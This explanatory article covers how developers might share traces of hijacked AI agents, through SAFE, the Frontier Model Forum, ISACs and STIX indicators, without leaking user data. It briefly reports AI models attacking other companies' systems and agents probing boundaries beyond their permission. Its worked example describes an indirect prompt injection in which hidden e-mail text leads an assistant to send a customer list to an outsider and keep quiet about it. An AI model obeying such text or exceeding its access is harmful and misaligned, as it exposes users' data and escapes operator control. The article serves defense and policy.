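# Sharing traces of compromised AI agents for collective defense without leaking user data

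## What an agent trace records and how an attack enters it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as e-mail, files, a browser or a database. The software around the model keeps a trace of each run, which records what the agent read, decided and did. When hostile text hijacks an agent, the trace is evidence of how the attack worked, and other developers could use it to protect their own agents. But the trace also tends to contain the user's private data and the trade secrets of the operator, the company that runs the agent. Developers who want to warn one another must therefore decide what to share. One proposal, SAFE, would pool full incident records in confidence. Others would share only the technical fingerprints of an attack or the lessons drawn from it.

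### The record of one run

An agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model everything relevant so far, and the model replies. If the reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to what it sends next. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) sorts the messages by four roles: system (standing instructions), user (the person's requests), assistant (the model's replies) and tool (results from outside). A trace, or trajectory, is the ordered record of the requests, messages and tool runs. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds an optional element, the "thought" in which the model reasons about its next action. Some providers hide this reasoning.

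How much a trace keeps depends on who built the logging, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes raw agent logs as flat text without a standard. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, has defined a list of fields for agents. Its *Gen AI* page attaches privacy warnings to many of them, including those an investigator would want most: input and output messages are "likely to contain sensitive information", and standing instructions, tool arguments and tool results may contain it.

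In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a tile wholesaler asks the company's AI assistant to file a supplier's invoice. The assistant files it, but while doing so also sends the wholesaler's customer list to a stranger.

| Step | What the trace records | Source | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions: the tools available, where invoices go, the sum below which they need no approval | Operator | Business method |
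| 2 | The request to file this month's invoice, with the clerk's name and account | User | Identity |
| 3 | A search of the clerk's mailbox for "invoice"; the log has also caught the access token that opens the mailbox | Agent; the token comes from the operator | Identity, credentials |
| 4 | The supplier's message, with prices and a contact's phone number | Tool | Identity, business method |
| 5 | A stranger's message that matches the same search: a dull note on invoice formats and, in white letters on white, a hidden instruction | Attacker, by way of the mail tool | Attack |
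| 6 | A line of reasoning that takes the hidden text for part of the filing procedure | Agent | Attack |
| 7 | The customer list: 212 names, addresses and agreed discounts | Tool | Identity, business method |
| 8 | An outgoing e-mail with the list, to the address given in step 5 | Agent; the address comes from the attacker, the list from the file tool | Identity, business method, attack |
| 9 | The invoice, saved in the right folder | Agent | Identity, business method |
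| 10 | A message telling the clerk by name that the invoice is filed | Agent | Identity |

The hidden instruction is written to look like a routine rule from the wholesaler's own IT staff. It says to send the customer list to an outside address and not to bother the user about it.

These labels have to attach to spans, stretches of text with a single origin, because one step can mix text from several origins. In step 8 the attacker supplied the address, the file tool supplied the list, and the agent put the two together. An exporter (the person or program that prepares a trace for release) who deletes the whole step removes the theft from the record, but keeping it releases the data of 212 customers. Somebody therefore has to work out where each span came from.

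Deleting the list from steps 7 and 8 would still leave copies of it in a complete log. Zheng and Yang point out that each request to the model carries the accumulated context, so the requests behind steps 9 and 10 contain the list again. In a long run, however, the software may replace older messages with summaries to save room, after which the hidden instruction may appear in the model's context only as a paraphrase.

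A trace can also reveal more about a person than names and addresses. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, gave language models the tool calls from 4,000 runs by synthetic users, without the conversations, and asked them to guess 17 personal attributes. The models were right 26.25% of the time, against 17.97% when they guessed without a trace. Tool arguments and results supplied most of the useful clues. The leak is modest, and the models almost never recovered exact identifiers (35 correct guesses in 16,000), but the clues come from spans that a search for names would miss.

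### How hostile text gets in

The stranger's e-mail is a prompt injection, which is text an attacker places in content an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The part the attacker wrote is the payload. A poisoned trace is the trace of a run that included hostile content meant to steer the agent, whether or not the agent followed it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, in which the text arrives inside a webpage, a document or a tool's output, as it did at the wholesaler. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* attributes agents' vulnerability to injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It also discusses what some practitioners call the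 "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The wholesaler's assistant had all three and used them in steps 7, 5 and 8 respectively. Removing any one of them would have stopped this theft, but an office assistant that cannot read mail from strangers, or cannot send mail, would be much less useful.

Commercial products have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker's e-mail could make the assistant send out sensitive data without a click from the user. Attacks can also spread misinformation. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for testing safety tools, includes one in which an injected instruction turns an unverified note about a biotech company into a regulatory alert, which the agent mails to business partners.

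The word "poisoned" can be confusing here because data poisoning usually means corrupting the examples a model learns from, so that the model itself becomes faulty. In the wholesaler's case, the run went wrong but the model didn't change. Such a run can still lead to a faulty model, because developers fine-tune models on successful traces. Zheng and Yang explain that this training typically scores only the text the assistant produced. The invoice run looks successful because the invoice is in its folder, so a developer who trained on it without noticing the payload would be teaching a model to take the actions recorded in steps 6 to 8.

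Google scanned several snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages, and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't give the underlying counts, and it described most of what it saw as unsophisticated. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of about half of the October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion addresses, which confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Many of the people who planted them were site owners trying to keep AI scrapers off their content. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 13 tried to extract data.

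The reassuring count of thirteen covers only public webpages. The wholesaler's attacker used a mailbox, which holds private data and which no public crawler reads. Both studies also began by searching for known phrases (3,963 in Khodayari and colleagues' case), so neither would have found an attack in new wording. Their finding that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections would be good news for anyone who wants to exchange attack patterns, but it may partly result from having searched for patterns.

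Attacks on office assistants therefore leave their evidence mostly in the victims' own traces, which outsiders cannot collect by crawling. Defenders will probably need these traces for some time. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### What the wholesaler could hand over

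It could release the complete, unaltered trace. Another developer could then feed the stranger's message to its own assistant, see whether that assistant obeys, and follow the failure step by step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much completeness matters. It collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had AI tools look for the step at which each run went irrecoverably wrong. The best static method picked the right step about 30% of the time with full traces and 17% with only the agents' outputs. With the ability to rerun the system as well, accuracy reached only 33%. These failures involved no attacker, but the gap between full and partial traces should carry over to attacks, because a payload is something the agent reads. An outputs-only log of the invoice run would show the odd decision in step 6 but nothing to explain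 it.

The recipient of the raw trace also gets the customer and discount information, and an access token that may still open the clerk's mailbox. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that traces of long tasks can exceed 100,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

A de-identified trace is the same record after the exporter has removed or replaced whatever points to a person or customer. *TrajLong* (2026), for example, prepared real users' agent runs as training material. Its pipeline replaced names, e-mail addresses, phone, identity and card numbers, passwords, access tokens and database logins. It also discarded entire runs that named companies prominently or involved internal documents. That rule would exclude the wholesaler's trace, because a customer list is an internal document.

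A more lenient exporter could replace the names with placeholders and keep the sequence of steps. The recipient could still test the payload and study steps 5 to 8, but might not be able to tell that the address in step 8 belonged to nobody the wholesaler dealt with, because placeholders look much alike. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measures this trade-off by scoring exported traces on what they disclose and whether they still support a diagnosis.

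The company would disclose much less if it released only an indicator, a pattern that suggests a known attack when it appears in other data. The indicator could be the stranger's address or a distinctive phrase from the payload, and it need not include any customer's name. Recipients can add either one to a mail filter within minutes and search their old logs for earlier visits by the same attacker. But they can't tell from an indicator why the assistant obeyed, and the attacker can get a new address about as quickly as defenders can block the old one.

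The wholesaler could instead share the lesson that an assistant should ask a person before it sends a file to an address it has just read in a message. That would help against payloads in any wording, and a developer can build it into an agent without seeing the trace. But the developer has to take the lesson on trust, because without the trace it is no longer linked to its evidence. Agents already distill lessons from their own past runs, and Zheng and Yang want each lesson to stay linked to the messages and tool results that support it, so that somebody can check or withdraw it later.

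### Sharing, reporting and response

The discussion so far concerns information that developers share with each other. After an attack, a company may also have to report the incident to the authorities, and it has to deal with the damage to its own operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) notes that people use the three terms interchangeably and explains how they differ.

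Incident response happens first. At the wholesaler, somebody cuts off the assistant's access to mail, replaces the token and finds out what left the company. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. The information generally flows one way. Information sharing is the continuing, largely voluntary exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments to defend against future attacks.

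The distinction matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the wholesaler's mail filter had stopped the message in step 8. Nothing would have left the company, and there might well be nothing to report, but the trace would still contain the same payload, which would be just as useful to the next developer. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits such cases better than mandatory reports. It also warns that companies will hold back if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report.

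The Forum runs its own exchange. In March 2025 its member firms agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they receive only for safety and security. The pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and is deliberately limited to the most serious risks of the most advanced models. A smaller company that has a trace containing an attack, such as a tile wholesaler, is not part of it.

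Members of older industries exchange threat information through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. In the United States, a presidential directive of May 1998 authorized each critical infrastructure sector to set one up. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* describes ISACs as private organizations controlled by their members. The National Council of ISACs now has 28 member organizations. Much of the sharing of cyber threat information between organizations depends on a common format. One standard format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which is written in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The stranger's address would fit into a STIX record, and members' filters could pick it up without anyone retyping it.

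The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a center of this kind for AI, an AI-ISAC that would share AI-security threat information, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

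## The case for pooling full incident records in confidence

While the American government's AI-ISAC remains under discussion, the industry has drafted its own exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched on July 27, 2026 to develop open security tools for AI. Members published the draft a week later and asked for comments. Under it, companies would report serious agent incidents to a common body in confidence, keep the full record of what happened, and get back recommendations drawn from all participants' failures. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE is meant to address the problem that companies investigate these incidents on their own and don't share what they learn.

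### Why supporters want the whole record

Ordinary software flaws are easier to share. A researcher finds the flaw, the vendor repairs the code, and a public identifier lets every customer check whether they have the repair, all without the first victim's files. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that this process doesn't suit agents. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. The fault often lies in the model's behavior, which varies from run to run, so there is no signature to match either.

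The theft at the wholesaler fits this description. The mail and file tools worked as their makers intended, and the assistant had permission to use both. The customer list got out because several ordinary conditions coincided: a hidden instruction read like office procedure, the model took it for procedure, the standing instructions didn't forbid it, and the outgoing mail tool accepted any address. A different model or a stricter mail tool might have prevented the theft. Even the same setup might have avoided it on another run, since a model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way.

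Nobody can tell beforehand which of these details will matter, which is a good reason to keep them together. If the wholesaler shared only the stranger's e-mail, another developer might test it on its own assistant, see the assistant ignore it, and wrongly conclude that the assistant was not at risk. The full record would show which model version and instructions the e-mail had worked against, so the developer could vary its own setup accordingly. The experiments by Chen and colleagues partly support this. Full traces made the decisive step easier to find, but AI tools still missed it in most runs, so a pool would also need people who are good at reading traces.

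Sometimes the fact that explains an incident lies outside the company. SAFE's reviewers would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tool provider had invalidated a safeguard the operator relied on, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Suppose the wholesaler's mail provider stopped stripping invisible text from messages after an update. The trace would show the white letters arriving, but not why they had never arrived before. Someone with similar records from the provider's other customers could probably work out why.

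Krell expects near misses to be the most useful incidents to share, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, as the safety science literature does, although it found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. But the trace of a near miss contains as much user data as the trace of a successful attack. The wholesaler's trace would contain data on all 212 customers even if a filter had stopped the theft.

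However thorough a company is, it can't tell from its own records what its incident has in common with those at other companies. The wholesaler sees one odd e-mail. An analyst with forty such records might see that in thirty of them the agent could mail a file to an address it had never used before, and that the wording of the e-mails hardly mattered. Reporting to a single developer doesn't solve this. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes researchers who find a flaw that affects many AI developers but tell only one. The paper proposes a center that would route each report to everyone concerned. SAFE, too, would notify the organizations affected.

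This is a good case for somebody studying the complete record, but it is less clear that an outsider has to do it. The wholesaler could keep the trace, have a consultant study it, and send the exchange a page of findings. Analysts could then compare the forty pages, and would miss only the patterns that none of the forty investigators thought worth writing down. The case for pooling raw records depends on there being many such patterns. SAFE is still a draft, so it has no cases to show this.

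### What members would report and keep

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the draft SAFE guidelines came out shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had attacked other companies' systems. Those models weren't following an attacker's instructions, and the draft covers much more than hijacked agents.

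According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. The wholesaler's invoice run qualifies because the customer list was confidential, even if the assistant was only trying to file an invoice. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

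It is harder to decide whether members should report a hostile instruction that an assistant read and ignored. An assistant with a busy mailbox may see many of these, and reporting them all would fill the exchange with junk mail, but reporting none would lose payloads that might work on someone else's agent. The exchange's usefulness against prompt injection therefore depends heavily on which near misses the final rules include.

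After a reportable event, members would preserve a long list of evidence. Campus Technology and Axios between them mention:

- prompts, traces, tool calls, logs and a complete timeline
- configurations, and the versions of the model and its safeguards
- the outside software and services that the agent depended on
- permissions, human approvals, credentials and the identities under which programs ran

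An investigator would have good reason to want most of these. Version numbers make it possible to rerun the attack against the same model. Permissions show what else the agent could have reached, and approvals show whether a person allowed the action. Credentials are riskier to include, because a store of working tokens from a hundred companies would attract attackers. The investigator needs to know which token opened the clerk's mailbox and whether anyone has used it since, but a label for the token would usually be enough.

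Both outlets describe this as evidence that members would *preserve*, which doesn't necessarily mean they would share it. The wholesaler could keep its trace on its own drive and send the exchange a summary. NVIDIA, at least, seems to want more than that. Justin Boitano, a vice president there, told Axios that the harness, the software around the model, is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it has visibility into everything the agent does. He wants cybersecurity experts to have access to these recorders after an accident. If SAFE collects summaries and requests traces only in exceptional cases, it will protect users' privacy much better but lose some of the advantage its supporters claim for it.

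Large companies can already produce full incident records. Uber has released parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's activity, from the prompt through the reasoning and tool calls to the outcome. It handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices and other endpoints, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A tile wholesaler has no such system and would depend on whatever its assistant's supplier had chosen to log.

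### From the discovery to the published lesson

Suppose the wholesaler discovers the theft on a Thursday morning and all of SAFE's deadlines run from then. It tells other affected organizations as soon as it can. It must tell its customers by Sunday morning, within the 72-hour limit that Cybersecurity Dive reports for credible data exposures. It must send the exchange an initial confidential report by the following Wednesday, four business days after the discovery. Within 30 days it publishes a preliminary factual report, and within 90 days it provides an update on what it has repaired.

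After four business days, the company will still be working out what data got out, and it's unlikely that anyone will have checked a trace of perhaps 100,000 tokens for personal data. An early report will therefore tend to contain either very little of the trace or an unredacted version.

The 30-day report is public, even though the system is confidential, and the company writes it about itself. The draft makes this duty "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which a company could use to justify publishing little or nothing. If the wholesaler publishes a report, leaving out its name won't hide much from its customers, who heard about the theft four weeks earlier and will recognize it.

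The exchange's publications would reveal much less than the records it collects. The Linux Foundation mentions reusable tests, machine-readable policies, detection rules, reference configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. Analysts could turn the invoice run into a test with the stranger's e-mail, a harmless destination address and an invented customer list. Any developer could then try it on an assistant without learning whom the original attack had hit.

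Campus Technology gives examples of recommendations that might follow when an agent gets into real systems by mistake. Operators could block all outgoing network connections by default, list the targets an agent may touch, have someone independent check its isolation, monitor its actions as they happen, and make it stop automatically whenever the limits of its task are uncertain. A list of permitted addresses would also have worked for the wholesaler's mail, because an assistant that may write only to those addresses can't send a file to a stranger, whatever instructions the stranger's e-mail contains.

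Companies would thus submit full records to SAFE, which would release something close to indicators and lessons. Exchanging only indicators or lessons differs from SAFE mainly in who distills the records and how much private data leaves the company before that happens.

### Who would hold the records

The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 within a week of its launch. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. They want it to include model developers, companies that deploy AI, their business customers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", and no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. The same procedures would apply to open and proprietary AI systems.

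On September 2, 2026, the alliance moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects on which competing companies work together. The move should reassure anyone who feared that NVIDIA would run the exchange, but it doesn't settle who would read the reports. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) points out that reports would go to the alliance itself, with no independent recipient. Many of the alliance's members compete with each other, so a software company that reported an incident in full would be sending its agent's standing instructions, which may have taken months to get right, to a body that includes its rivals.

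OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents preceded the draft, had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance by early September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Google was also absent when the draft came out. Their absence matters because a large model developer, unlike other members, can respond to a successful attack on its model by changing the model, which benefits every agent built on it. SAFE was still open for comments in September on the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*.

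In its announcement, the Linux Foundation promises confidentiality and respect for existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, but doesn't specifically address users' personal data. TinyFish reports that de-identification is one of the draft's design principles, but that no working procedure for it exists yet. Somebody has to remove the names, and it matters a great deal whether they do so before or after the trace leaves the company. The exchange also needs a rule on how long it keeps a trace, and the clerk and the 212 customers may want to know that there is one. The customers would learn from the 72-hour notice that a thief has their data, but not necessarily that an industry body is about to receive it too.

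### The aviation model

The idea for SAFE came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential system through which pilots and others report mistakes and hazards. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's license, describes using it in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While he was flying in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and an instruction to "remain clear" of a busy airspace sounded like permission to enter it. The plane crossed a corner of the airspace. The error had no consequences, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day.

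Accascina sent a report to NASA. The most important feature of the system is that NASA receives the reports, because it has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, holds that power. NASA removes whatever identifies the reporter before anyone else sees the report. It returns the identifying part of the form to the pilot as proof of filing and doesn't keep a copy.

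The proof is useful if the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way. According to TinyFish, the FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. SAFE has no equivalent waiver or any other formal safe harbor.

NASA then puts the anonymous reports in a database that anyone can search, and shares lessons from them in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*. According to TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports over the decades and has never exposed a reporter's identity.

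Accascina likes the comparison with SAFE but thinks the drafters left out the trusted public body that makes the original work by standing between those who report and those who might use the reports against them. Accascina would also like a firmer rule on publication, under which reports stay confidential and lessons are public by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it shouldn't decide alone whether publication is safe, because it may come to judge safety by the risk to its own reputation. Publishing the lessons also matters because many people build agents with openly available models and will never join an alliance. If the lessons don't reach them, they will repeat mistakes that members already understand.

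The comparison is also weak because the two kinds of data differ. Investigators read a flight recorder, Boitano's example, after a crash, while NASA's system relies on accounts that people write themselves. An account like Accascina's might fill a page and name a place, an aircraft and perhaps a controller, but it would contain nothing about any passenger. An analyst can make it anonymous in a few minutes. The invoice trace has names in most of its steps, and most of those people had no part in the incident and didn't choose to report it. NASA's excellent record of protecting reporters is therefore weak evidence that an exchange could protect the people who appear in a trace.

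SAFE's supporters reasonably argue that written accounts like those pilots send would not be enough for agent incidents. Accascina knew what had come over the radio and could explain why entering the airspace had seemed right. The clerk at the wholesaler saw only a message that the invoice was filed. The assistant can produce an explanation if asked, but it may not match what actually led the model to send the list. Investigators therefore have to rely on the trace, so supporters want it shared despite everything else it contains.

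### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggested that Forum membership might explain why they had stayed out of an earlier coalition, and it may also explain their absence from the Open Secure AI Alliance. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon take part in both.

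The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of what members can share under the March 2025 agreement. They include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other hostile inputs, the identity and methods of suspected attackers, and signs that a model could help with biological weapons or act on its own. The stranger's e-mail to the wholesaler is a hostile input, but the theft of 212 tile buyers' details is much less serious than the harm the Forum has in mind.

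Unlike SAFE, this exchange is running. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these had helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. It gave no figures for how much members had shared or how many attacks this had stopped. By April 2026 members were reportedly also using the exchange against model copying, in which a competitor trains its own model on answers from a member's model.

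The Forum's experience shows that direct competitors will exchange sensitive security information if the group is small, the lawyers have agreed on the terms and everyone has a similar problem. It is weaker support for pooling full records, because the Forum mostly mentions sharing attack material and safety practices, and a jailbreak can usually be shared without the rest of the conversation.

In its progress report, the Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, which are both the companies' concerns. Neither the original announcement nor the progress report mentions users' personal data. The omission may be harmless as long as members exchange isolated prompts. It would matter more if they attached the conversations or agent runs the prompts came from, and evidence of model copying consists largely of what customers'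 accounts have asked a model. The question will become more pressing if the exchange grows, and in February the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

### The planned government center

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the AI-ISAC, which would serve all U.S. critical infrastructure sectors. A government-backed center could reach hospitals, banks and power companies that have little interest in joining an alliance of technology firms. It could also provide something like the public intermediary that Accascina says SAFE lacks, although sending incident records to the department would be riskier than sending them to NASA because the department has its own law enforcement agencies.

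The IT-ISAC, the existing center for the information technology industry, argues that a new body may be unnecessary because the current centers could do the work. They already have members, staff and confidentiality rules, and a company that has just lost its customer list would rather not have to choose among several exchanges. But an attack on an office assistant can hit a hospital and a tile wholesaler in the same week, so centers organized by industry would have to share information with each other quickly.

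CISA also has a voluntary route, and its AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook of January 2025 explains how companies can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. The government has not yet decided whether AI-ISAC members would send it traces or what would happen to the personal data in them. If the new center works like the old ones, its members will probably share mostly indicators.

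## The case for exchanging attack indicators in standard formats

Existing sharing centers exchange attack indicators in formats that their members' security software can read. Some researchers want to extend those formats to AI agents instead of building a new kind of exchange. The wholesaler would keep its trace and share only the address and hidden text that the attacker had put into it, perhaps with a rule for recognizing similar text.

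Sharing only the address and the hidden text is much easier to do safely. Checking a whole trace for personal data could take days, but these two items fit on half a page, and anyone at the wholesaler can see that none of the 212 customers appears in them. Somebody should still read the text before it is shared, because an attacker who has studied the company may have addressed the clerk by name or copied the IT manager's signature.

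Indicators also help companies that have nobody to study traces. A hospital can search its mail for an attacker's email address without knowing anything about language models, and report what it finds. If forty companies do this, analysts can see when the attacks began and which industries they hit, without any company releasing a trace.

### How a STIX record describes the theft

OASIS (2021), the standards consortium that maintains STIX, approved version 2.1 in June of that year. The format grew out of specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security had contributed. A STIX record is a graph in which relationships connect objects of various types. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines several dozen types, but the theft needs only a few:

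- A *cyber-observable object* holds one fact about a network or computer, such as an e-mail address or a file.
- *Observed data* records that somebody saw those facts, between which times and how often, without interpreting them.
- An *indicator* holds a pattern to search for and the date from which the pattern is valid. It can also have an expiry date.
- An *attack pattern* describes a technique that attackers use.
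- A *relationship* links two objects and names the link, for example "indicates" or "based-on".
- A *marking* tells recipients how far they may pass an object on.

STIX has no type for text given to a language model. David Greenwood of dogesec, a maker of threat intelligence software, has proposed one called ai-prompt, and the record below uses it for the stranger's hidden instruction. A placeholder replaces the instruction. To save space, the record uses short labels instead of the long identifiers and omits several required fields, such as creation dates.

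```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "objects": [
    {"type": "email-addr", "id": "email-addr--1",
     "value": "stranger@attacker.example",
     "object_marking_refs": ["TLP:GREEN"]},

    {"type": "ai-prompt", "id": "ai-prompt--1",
     "value": "[placeholder for the hidden instruction]",
     "object_marking_refs": ["TLP:AMBER"],
     "extensions": {
       "extension-definition--1": {"extension_type": "new-sco"}}},

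    {"type": "observed-data", "id": "observed-data--1",
     "first_observed": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z",
     "last_observed": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z",
     "number_observed": 1,
     "object_refs": ["email-addr--1", "ai-prompt--1"]},

    {"type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--1",
     "name": "Address that collects stolen customer lists",
     "pattern_type": "stix",
     "pattern": "[email-addr:value = 'stranger@attacker.example']",
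     "valid_from": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z",
     "object_marking_refs": ["TLP:GREEN"]},

    {"type": "attack-pattern", "id": "attack-pattern--1",
     "name": "Indirect prompt injection"},

    {"type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--1",
     "relationship_type": "indicates",
     "source_ref": "indicator--1",
     "target_ref": "attack-pattern--1"},

    {"type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--2",
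     "relationship_type": "based-on",
     "source_ref": "indicator--1",
     "target_ref": "observed-data--1"}
  ]
}
```

A mail filter can use the indicator to find any message to or from the stranger. The relationships connect the indicator to the technique and to the e-mail in which the wholesaler saw the address. The field for an object's creator is optional, so a center could pass the record on without telling other members who sent it.

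### Who may see the record and how it travels

GREEN and AMBER are labels from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of markings that senders use to limit how far recipients may share information. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains five of these markings.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
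| AMBER | The same, plus clients of the organization who need it |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The wholesaler has marked the address GREEN because blocking it is most useful when many companies do so. It has marked the payload AMBER to keep it from people who might reuse it. STIX also allows different labels for different fields of one object.

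If the wholesaler sends AMBER material to an ISAC, the center's managers may pass it to all members, but they need the wholesaler's agreement to do the same with AMBER+STRICT material. A company that pays another firm to look after its security may not show that firm AMBER information without the sender's permission. This is awkward for small companies like a tile wholesaler, which is quite likely to have such an arrangement. The sender can add a note giving permission, but must anticipate the need.

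TLP labels are not legally binding, as CISA points out, so they work only among organizations that trust each other. They are adequate for an indicator, because a careless recipient can leak only what the attacker wrote, but they would give the customer list little protection.

A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), defines how computers exchange the records over HTTPS, the protocol behind secure websites. According to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on #TAXII v2.1*, it can also carry other formats, so a center could use the same servers for other kinds of incident report. The center keeps records in collections, perhaps one for each group of members that trust each other, and members' software fetches new records or adds its own.

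OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII* also mentions channels that members could subscribe to, but leaves them to a later version. Until then, the software has to keep checking for updates. If it checks every five minutes, the stranger's address can be in every member's filter within five minutes of the wholesaler uploading it. Noticing the theft and deciding to report it will take much longer.

### Treating a prompt as an indicator

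Security teams have long used indicators of compromise, which are files, network addresses and similar clues that suggest a break-in. The researcher Thomas Roccia extended the idea to language models with the term "indicator of prompt compromise", meaning a prompt, or the intent behind it, that suggests someone is trying to make an AI system break its rules. Roccia sorts these indicators into prompt manipulation, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs.

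Greenwood's proof of concept stores the text of a prompt separately from the judgment about it. The ai-prompt object holds the text, and an indicator holds one of Roccia's categories and a confidence score, which analysts can revise without changing the text. A relationship links the indicator to a technique in ATLAS, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so companies that describe an attack in different words can still file it under the same entry.

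Adding the new object type requires a second object, an extension definition, which names the type and points to a machine-readable description of its fields. Nobody needs permission to create an extension. Under OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), whoever writes one can offer it to the consortium's public repository, publish it elsewhere or keep it within a private group. Recipients don't have to support it, and their software may skip an unfamiliar extension or refuse to process the content at all, so the wholesaler would be safer sending the address in a separate record. Different groups could also write competing definitions of a prompt object, in which case OASIS could adopt one into a future version of STIX.

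Recognizing the prompt when it turns up again is harder. In the first version of the proof of concept, the indicator matched the exact text, so an attacker could defeat it by changing a word. Greenwood's follow-up for dogesec replaces the exact match with a rule in NOVA, a rule language that Roccia developed for detecting hostile prompts. A NOVA rule can search a text for keywords, measure how close its meaning is to a given description, and have a language model answer a question about the text.

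A rule for the stranger's instruction might include the keyword "customer list" and the description "send a company file to an outside address without telling the user". The model could also judge whether the text gives orders to an assistant. Whoever writes the rule decides which of these tests a text has to meet. Greenwood's example rule is for prompts that ask for a program that takes commands over a network, but it matches only texts that contain the word "socket", so an attacker can escape it by using a different word. Comparing meanings is intended to catch such rewording, but it can't if the rule also requires a keyword.

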